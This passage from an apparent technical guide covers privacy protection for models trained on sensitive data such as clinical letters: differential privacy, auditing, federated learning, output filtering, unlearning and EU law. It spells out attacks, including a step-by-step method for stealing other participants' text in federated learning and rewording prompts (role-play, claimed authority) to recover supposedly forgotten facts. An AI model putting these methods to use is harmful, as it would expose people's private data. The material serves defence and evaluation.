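where μ is the most that one record can shift the result, divided by the spread of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. An epsilon of 8 with a δ of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a μ of about 1.67. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this limits an attack to about 8% of members instead of 99.97%. That is still nearly 80 times better than guessing, and training with many steps follows the formula only approximately. But a developer who publishes only epsilon and δ leaves out information that a patient could use.

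### Why the guarantee survives poisoning

The definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs in which an attacker wrote all the other records. Abadi and colleagues explicitly allow for this case. Mislabelled copies of a photograph can make its gradient very long, but step 2 shortens the gradient to the cap, and the noise does not depend on the data. Capping the loss adds no noise and gives no such guarantee.

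Poisoning can still increase leakage up to the limit set by epsilon. Ordinary attacks usually reveal far less than that limit permits, and a developer may come to rely on this margin. Differential privacy does not guarantee the margin, and the attack through a tampered base model eliminated most of it.

### Choosing what to protect

An epsilon means little unless the developer states what counts as one record. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 in 10 billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate record. The limit for several records together is roughly epsilon times their number, so a secret that appeared in seven sequences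 would have an epsilon of about 14, which offers no real protection.

A patient with ten letters in a hospital's training data has the same problem if the guarantee covers single letters. The hospital can instead treat everything from one patient as a single record and cap its combined effect. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) recommend guarantees that cover all of a person's data wherever the developer can match data to people. Such a guarantee reduces accuracy more, because a hospital with 100,000 letters from 5,000 patients then has only 5,000 records to hide each one among. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) considered epsilon, δ and the unit of privacy (here, the letter or the patient) essential to describing a guarantee.

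There is no agreed value for epsilon. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) cites guidance that 0.1 generally gives strong protection and values below 1 are reasonable, while many real systems have used values from 1 to 20. A hospital can also derive epsilon from the attack it wants to prevent. To stop anyone from finding more than 1% of patients at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it must set epsilon to at most ln(1% / 0.1%), or about 2.3.

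The developer must also decide which stage of training to protect. Private fine-tuning is usually enough for a hospital whose sensitive data enter only at that stage. It does not protect people whose data were used to train the base model. *VaultGemma* warns that calling a privately fine-tuned model "private" can therefore give a false sense of security. For example, if the base model has memorised a leaked copy of a patient's letter, private fine-tuning will not remove it.

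### The cost in accuracy and computing

VaultGemma is the best evidence of how much performance a language model loses when it is trained with differential privacy from the start. Google compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
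| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna estimate that VaultGemma is roughly five years behind non-private models. Some of the difference from Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older design and training methods, not from privacy. But differential privacy would be expected to cause a large loss on general knowledge, since many of the answers probably appear in only a few documents.

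Google detected no memorisation in the Gemma model it trained with differential privacy. It ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages, and the model never produced a passage's true ending, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount.

Training with differential privacy takes more computing mainly because of the added noise. A larger batch spreads the same noise over more records, so VaultGemma was trained on about 518,000 sequences in each of its 100,000 updates. The training ran on 2,048 chips and processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over a 13-trillion-token dataset. The program also had to calculate and clip a separate gradient for every sequence, whereas ordinary training needs only their total.

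McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing by training models with 4.5 to 778 million weights. Computing is proportional to

model size × batch size × sequence length × number of updates

so the huge batches have to come at the expense of something else. The best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Extra computing sometimes brings almost no improvement unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger epsilon. A hospital with a few thousand patients therefore cannot simply buy its way out of the loss in accuracy.

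Google next worked on making private fine-tuning easier. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies to fine-tune models on their own data, but did not announce a new pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs far less computing than pretraining, but doing it privately can still severely reduce accuracy, as it did for the chatbots that Zhang and colleagues tried to keep from reciting users' queries.

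### Auditing the guarantee with canaries

A proof gives an upper limit on epsilon, but it applies only if the code does what the proof assumes. A programmer who forgets to clip one layer's gradients breaks the guarantee, and the model may show no sign of it. An audit attacks the model and calculates the smallest epsilon that could explain the attack's success. Ignoring δ, the earlier formula gives

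ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

If an attack finds 10% of canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, epsilon must be at least 2.3, so a developer who promised an epsilon of 1 has made a mistake in the proof or the code.

Measuring those rates used to require training hundreds of models, some with a particular canary and some without it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to measure them with one model and many canaries.

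1. Create a set of canaries and flip a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score every canary with a membership test. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses and find the smallest epsilon that makes such a good result plausible.

Under a guarantee of epsilon, each guess has at most an e^ε / (e^ε + 1) chance of being right. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. With an epsilon of 2.2, the expected number would be 90, but a lower epsilon could also produce 90 by luck, so the auditor can be 95% confident only that epsilon is at least about 1.6.

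Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a promised epsilon of 4. Their auditor could see the weights at every step and measured an epsilon of at least 1.8. The result is usually lower when the auditor sees only the finished model. *UniAud* (2025) reports that the best earlier audit of this kind measured about 1.3 for the same promised epsilon. An audit in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) measured at most 0.131 for a promised epsilon of 1.

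These gaps may exist because the attacks are too weak, so they do not show that the models are safer than promised. In one-run audits, the canaries also interfere with one another, which weakens the audit. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reduces the interference but still measures less leakage than audits that train many models. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the canaries to leak more, which helps at larger epsilons but not consistently at an epsilon of 1, where the noise hides most of the signal.

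Audits of language models need different canaries. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) used tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues instead had a language model write made-up emails, with its settings adjusted to favour unlikely words. The emails were odd enough to stand out but close enough to normal text for the audited model to memorise.

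They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on the Enron emails with noise only 1/256 as large as the cap, which is far too little for a meaningful guarantee. The noise still reduced the leak sharply, and for every older kind of canary the leak fell below the level they consider concerning, which is finding 75% of members at a false-positive rate of 25%. For some of the new canaries it stayed above that level, so an audit using only the older ones would have passed an unsafe model.

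An outsider can audit a released model without planting anything in its training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) uses records already known to be in or out of the training data. The auditor has to correct for other differences between the two groups, such as the records' dates, which distorted early tests of language models.

### The argument over large epsilons

Many developers use an epsilon of 8 or more because smaller values reduce accuracy too much. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) agree that the formal guarantee is "essentially vacuous" from about 7 upwards, but argue that it assumes an unrealistic attacker who knows every record except one. They consider an attacker who knows only that the training data are a random half of a larger pool. Against this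 attacker, one private method, which picks an answer at random from a list and favours the better ones, protected some datasets as well at an epsilon of 7.5 as the formal guarantee would at 0.1. The attacker could correctly guess whether a record was in the training data at most 52.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the formal guarantee at 7.5.

There are other reasons to expect less leakage than the worst case. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD defends against someone who holds the weights, while a chatbot's users see only its outputs. The risk also depends on what the attacker wants to recover. If a patient's record is left out of training, an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a random six-digit number in it. Training on the record with an epsilon of 8 can raise that chance by a factor of at most 2,981, to 0.3%, if the number appears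 in no other record. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023) calculates that, for a large collection of medical scans, the worst-case risk of reconstructing an image stays below 0.05% at an epsilon of up to 8. However, an epsilon of 8 gives almost no protection to a yes-or-no diagnosis.

Critics reply that this gives up the main advantage of differential privacy. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that a developer who uses a large epsilon has to test whether the model is safe, which a proof was supposed to make unnecessary. The worst leak that epsilon allows is also sometimes the typical one. Suppose a survey program reports each person's true yes-or-no answer 90% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Its epsilon is only ln 9, or about 2.2, yet anyone who reads an answer knows the truth with 90% certainty.

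Tests of privately fine-tuned language models leave it unclear how well differential privacy protects training data in practice. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked Pythia 1B with RMIA after fine-tuning it on several datasets. Without differential privacy, the attack's average AUC was 0.98 for text unlike the base model's training data and 1.00 for text like it. Training with an epsilon of 8 lowered these averages to 0.73 and 0.78, which would still be a serious leak.

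But an epsilon of 0.1 gave AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64, and no attack on a model with that guarantee can have an AUC above about 0.53, so some of the signal must come from something other than the leak that the guarantee limits. One possibility is the reference model, which Marek and colleagues trained on a different part of the same dataset. If that part included the non-members, the reference model's low loss on them would distinguish them from members regardless of what the target model had learned. When they used the original base model as the reference in a simpler attack, the AUC at an epsilon of 8 was only 0.51 to 0.55.

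On balance, a large epsilon is much better than no differential privacy, but the evidence that it protects data comes from attacks that people have tried. The case for a large epsilon is weakest against a strong attacker, such as one who poisons the data and so knows many of the records. Lowy and colleagues assume that an attacker lacks this knowledge. Their simulations also show less benefit for varied data, where outliers are more common. A hospital that pools data with partners it does not trust, or worries about its most unusual patients, needs a small epsilon.

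### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy does not hide a fact that many records share. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma will generally be able to provide information that appears in many training sequences. That is desirable when the information is the capital of France, but not when it is a rumour about a named patient that dozens of colleagues mention in their emails. Even a guarantee covering everything one person wrote would not protect the patient, because the rumour appears in many people's emails.

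Property inference is a more extreme case. If the share of HIV patients among 10,000 records rises from 5% to 10%, 500 records have changed. The privacy limit for those 500 records together is about 500 times epsilon, which is too loose to rule out any attack. A model that failed to reflect such a difference would also be less useful to doctors.

Differential privacy fails to stop planted false claims for the same reason. An epsilon of 1 tightly limits the effect of one poisoned document, but the combined limit for 250 documents is too loose to be useful. DP-SGD also doesn't distinguish false statements from true ones, so if enough documents repeat a false claim, the model learns it as it would any other common pattern.

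## Other defences, and how to tell whether they work

Training with differential privacy often reduces accuracy by more than a team will accept. The alternatives below reduce it less but have no proof of privacy, so the evidence for each is that attacks against it have failed. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on clinical letters could apply them in roughly the order given, starting with the data and ending with requests to delete a letter after release.

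### Cleaning the data

The hospital can begin by deleting names, addresses and phone numbers from the letters, since a model cannot reproduce a patient's phone number from training data that doesn't contain it. The remaining details may still identify people. In *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of privacy measures, Oualha warns that an attacker can match them against another dataset. For example, a letter about a 93-year-old beekeeper with a rare cancer could identify the patient without a name. Replacing names with pseudonyms keeps each patient's letters linked, but anyone who obtains the table of real names can reverse it, and many legal systems still treat pseudonyms as personal data.

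Removing duplicates should help too, because models memorise repeated text far more readily. Clinical letters often contain paragraphs copied from earlier letters, so the hospital should look for near-copies as well as exact ones. Removing duplicates cannot protect a detail that appears only once, or stop an attacker whose planted sentences are all different.

The hospital can look for poisoned records at the same time. A check for duplicates or suspicious labels should catch Tramèr and colleagues' mislabelled copies. Even an imperfect filter has some value, because disguising the copies weakened the attack. Draganov and colleagues found that planted text is harder to filter. A strict filter may also discard genuine records of unusual patients, which the model needs to perform well on similar patients.

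### Changing the training

Regularisation means changing the training so that the model fits its examples less closely. A common form is a penalty on large weights, which nearly stopped a simple membership test in Chen and colleagues' poisoning experiments but made the model somewhat less accurate. A newer method, RelaxLoss, sets a minimum for the training loss and adjusts the weights to raise the loss whenever a batch's average falls below it. This keeps the average loss of members from becoming suspiciously low, but a single odd record can still stand out.

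In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested RelaxLoss and four other defences on CIFAR-10. They tuned each one for privacy while keeping the model's accuracy at or above 88%. Against RelaxLoss and two of the others, their attacks found roughly 30% to 70% of mislabelled training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Another approach changes what the model learns from. Leaving users' queries out of the training loss almost stopped a tampered base model from reproducing them, though it does not protect private answers. More elaborate methods, such as data-free distillation, train the released model only on the outputs of other models.

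1. Train a first model on the private images.
2. Use it to generate artificial images.
3. Train the released model on the artificial images, with the first model's answers as labels.

LiRA identified 72% of mislabelled members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even though the released model was never trained on a private image. Some earlier work had argued that the method was private because the artificial images did not resemble the real ones.

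SELENA, a related method, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data. The released model then learns the predictions for each record only from models that did not train on that record. But a record can still leak through a similar one. Suppose the data contain two nearly identical X-rays, one of them mislabelled. Models that trained on the mislabelled X-ray tend to give the other one the wrong label too, and the released model learns the mistake from them. The attack found 14% of mislabelled images when they had no duplicate, and 53% when a duplicate was in the data half the time. When the duplicate was always present, the attack was nearly perfect.

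### Keeping the data local

Federated learning lets several hospitals train a model together without pooling their letters. A central server averages their weight changes and sends everyone the updated model.

An ordinary participant who follows all the rules can still recover other participants' sentences from the average, as Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*.

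1. Calculate the average update from two successive versions of the model, and remove your own contribution. With c participants,

   others' average = (c × overall average − own update) / (c − 1)

2. List the tokens in the others' text. In many models, each token has its own row of input weights, which changes only if the token appeared in the training text.
3. Build candidate sentences from these tokens, favouring those that fit the update and read naturally.
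4. Calculate the update that each candidate would have caused. Keep the candidate if that pattern appears in the others' average at a consistent strength.
5. Subtract the confirmed sentences' effects and repeat the search on what is left.

In one test, four other participants each trained Pythia 160M on 32 short passages from film reviews. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 passages exactly. Removing those passages exposed others, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false recoveries. The attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences when the number of tokens in the combined text was up to four times the model's hidden dimension (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). It recovered all 32 short emails in another test. Earlier attacks recovered nothing exactly under the same conditions.

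The attack recovers less as participants combine more text in each update, with recovery falling towards zero. The full version works only on models with a particular internal layout, which Pythia and GPT-J share. For longer emails, at a limit of 96 tokens, only two-thirds of the recovered sentences were real, although Shrikanth and colleagues emphasise that every sentence they recovered was correct.

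Adding random noise to the shared updates stopped exact recovery at every level tested. Clipping the updates made no difference, probably because clipping only shrinks them and the attack estimates each sentence's strength anyway. Encrypting the individual updates would not help either, since the attack uses only the combined result that every participant receives.

Images may be even more exposed to someone who sees an update before averaging. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128, without interfering with training. Hospitals that use federated learning therefore still need to add noise, which reduces accuracy.

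### Limiting the outputs

After training, the hospital can restrict what the model returns. A defence called HAMP replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep the possible answers in the same order. Against HAMP, LiRA, which relies on the scores, found only 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues ignored the scores, queried the model with 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each image, and recorded which ones it labelled correctly. This attack found almost three times as many members. HAMP has to leave the top answer unchanged to be useful, so it cannot hide the information in that answer.

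For a language model, a filter can compare each reply with the training text and block long matches. It also needs to catch near-copies, which accounted for more than half of the risk in Cooper and colleagues' example from *The Great Gatsby*. But a filter can also leak information. If the service blocks a reply only when it matches a private letter, an attacker who gets the model to repeat a suspected sentence learns from the block that the sentence was in the data. Filtering every reply that contains personal details, whether or not they come from the training data, would reveal less.

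*Robust Privacy* describes a defence for classifiers that works on each query and needs no retraining. The service adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the model's most common answer. It can prove, with a chosen level of confidence, that any input within a certain distance would have received the same answer, so an attacker who sees the answer cannot tell these inputs apart.

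This works well against model inversion, which reconstructs a typical face by making small changes to an image and watching how the model's answer changes. The attack's success rate fell from 73% to 4%. At a weaker setting, the attack succeeded 21% of the time and the model was 98.4% accurate, whereas DP-SGD lowered accuracy to 61.7% for similar protection. The comparison favours the new defence, because DP-SGD limits the effect of single records and a typical face depends on many. The benefit was smaller for hidden attributes. When an attacker tried to work out a numerical field from the model's answer, the median range of possible values widened by about 27%.

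Each query takes more computation because the model has to run many times. The defence leaves the weights unchanged, so it does nothing against someone who can download the model. It also does not stop an attacker from copying the model through repeated queries.

### Removing data after training

A patient may ask the hospital to delete a letter that a model has already learned from. Retraining the model without the letter would remove its influence, but this can take months for a large language model. Oualha describes a faster exact method, which divides the data into separate parts called shards, trains a model on each and combines their answers. To delete a letter, the hospital retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from a version saved before it was trained on the letter. With 20 equal shards, this takes at most a twentieth of the work of full retraining. But the hospital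 has to plan for it before training.

Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model until it stops giving the unwanted answers. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this approach in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* They trained a model with three billion weights on facts about 200 invented authors, then used several methods to make it forget two of them. They recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (1 December 2026).

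The usual measure, forget quality, compares the model's behaviour with that of a model that never trained on the forgotten authors. A value near 1 means the two are hard to tell apart. Gupta and colleagues then had another language model reword 40 questions in eight ways, for example by claiming authority or setting up a role-play, and retry when an attempt failed. An automated judge scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

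| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The recovery rates probably overstate what the model remembered. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven, and in two of the other three the judge had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak. One showcase recovery is that an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, an answer that a model never trained on this author might well give. Lucky guesses would raise the rate both with and without unlearning, so the small difference between the two rates is not conclusive either. Testing a model that was never trained on the two authors would show how many of the answers were guesses.

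Postcodes are harder to guess, so recovering them is stronger evidence that the information is still in the model. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model that had a perfect score for forgetting and gave nonsensical answers when asked for postcodes it was supposed to have forgotten. Examining the probabilities behind the answers recovered 97% of the postcodes. An attacker who sees only the chatbot's text could not use this method.

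Anthropic's research on hazardous knowledge about hacking had similar results. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report, 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave the highest probability to the right answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In some models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made suppressed answers the most probable again.

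Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some tests put back into the model the information they appear to recover. This is a serious problem for tests that retrain the model on the forgotten facts, but it does not explain the recovery of the postcodes, which came from the unlearned model's own probabilities.

Testing only in English may not be enough. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that forgetting can carry over poorly between languages, especially those with different scripts, although Gupta and colleagues found leaks in only 3% of replies to plainly translated questions. The hospital should also test the exact version it plans to release. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes a study in which compressing unlearned models to 4 bits per weight restored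 much of the forgotten knowledge.

Unlearning can also damage other knowledge. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), Ko, Just and colleagues searched for harmless questions that the original model could answer, and unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to up to 98.7% of them. Another design avoids this problem by keeping facts in a separate database that the model consults. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports that deleting entries from such a database made the model forget them effectively without making it less useful. Deletion protects only facts that the model has not also memorised in its weights.

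### Why defences look better than they are

Aerni and colleagues found that earlier studies had underestimated the leaks by about a factor of ten. Some of those studies used old attacks, or attacks that the defence blocked without removing the leak, as HAMP does with its random scores. Most also averaged their results over all records, even when they reported the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

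To show what averaging hides, Aerni and colleagues describe a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person was in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. For a test on N people,

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + 1/N

With 50,000 people, the attack completely exposes its one victim but looks at most 0.002 percentage points better than guessing. Real models have a milder version of this problem. Using 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, the researchers measured the risk to each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 4% of members overall, but it found the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

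The studies also compared their defences with poor versions of DP-SGD. None of the five original evaluations used a version with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so almost any other defence looked more useful.

### A fairer test

Training 20,000 models is too expensive for most teams. Aerni and colleagues propose a procedure that needs 64.

1. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and look for information that it leaves exposed.
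2. **Choose about 500 canaries that resemble the most vulnerable records.** Mislabelled images work for many classifiers. They do not work for a model that learns mainly from unlabelled images, so for such models the researchers used pictures from a different collection.
3. **Train 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries.** Attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as reference models.
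4. **Report the true-positive rate for the canaries alone.** The test makes 64 × 500, or 32,000, guesses. About 16,000 concern non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 errors, enough for a reasonable estimate.
5. **Compare the defence with DP-SGD tuned to the same accuracy.** Use current training methods, even if the resulting epsilon is too large to guarantee anything.

The canaries should differ from one another, or the model will learn their common pattern and memorise each one less. Choosing the 500 most exposed real images would also understate the worst case, because the attack found only 63% of them.

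This procedure raised the measured leak by a factor of between two and more than 50, and changed the ranking of the defences. Data-free distillation, which had looked like one of the safest, was the second worst. DP-SGD leaked less than all five at similar accuracy. A version with 91% accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times less than the other defences with comparable accuracy, even though its epsilon was above 100 million. At 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked about ten times less than HAMP, the best of the others.

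An epsilon that large gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so these results support DP-SGD only as a practical defence against known attacks. Models trained with two of the other defences were slightly more accurate, at 92% to 93%, and DP-SGD no longer gave reasonable protection when tuned to reach about 92%. All the experiments used CIFAR-10, so a hospital should repeat the comparison on its own data instead of relying on this ranking.

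### When a model counts as anonymous

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous information, so the developer of a model trained on patients' letters has a strong reason to argue that the model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. It noted that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

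Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from it and that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings cannot be considered anonymous.

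Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite position five months earlier. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), argued that language models store no personal data, and that storing a model is therefore not processing under the GDPR. The law can still apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), the authority reasoned that the information in a trained model lacks a direct, targeted link to individuals.

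The Hamburg argument fits most of what a model learns, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that completes a letter word for word or gives the right phone number for a named person. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, a law firm's analysis, takes a middle position. It treats a model as containing only the few personal details it has memorised, which can be retrieved with the right prompt. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt depends on the application. This position matches the technical evidence better, since some records are far easier to recover than others.

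Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, and opened a consultation on how to handle it. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* warns that national regulators may still reach different conclusions. But the EDPB's opinion asks them to take "utmost account" of its approach, so a developer in 2026 should prepare for the EDPB's test and not rely on Hamburg's view.

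### What a developer would need to show

IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises developers to document both likelihoods. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* says the assessment should cover accidental leaks and deliberate attacks, such as membership inference and model inversion. Neither source prescribes particular experiments, but a hospital could base its evidence on the tests for each kind of leak.

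| Risk | Test | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Someone identifies a patient in the training data | Adapted membership test on canaries that resemble the most exposed patients | True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
| Someone infers a hidden diagnosis | Attribute inference on patients in and out of the data | Gain over imputation, for each group of patients |
| Someone extracts a letter | Repeated sampling from the letter's true opening, counting near-copies | Chance of recovery for each letter within a realistic number of attempts |
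| An ordinary user receives private text | Search of typical conversations for training text | Number of leaks per million replies |
| A deleted record remains | Same attacks on the unlearned model and on one retrained without the record | Difference between the two |

If outsiders supplied any of the data, the hospital should repeat the tests with poisoned records. It should also run the tests on the version it will release, with the access real users will have. A model may pass behind a filtered service but fail if its weights are published for download.

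"Insignificant" has no agreed numerical value. The hospital would have to choose limits before testing and justify them by the harm a leak could cause. A 1% chance of recovering a standard greeting hardly matters, but the same chance of recovering a patient's HIV diagnosis would be hard to defend. If epsilon is small, a differential privacy guarantee that covers all of a patient's letters would strengthen the hospital's case, because it also limits attacks the hospital did not test.
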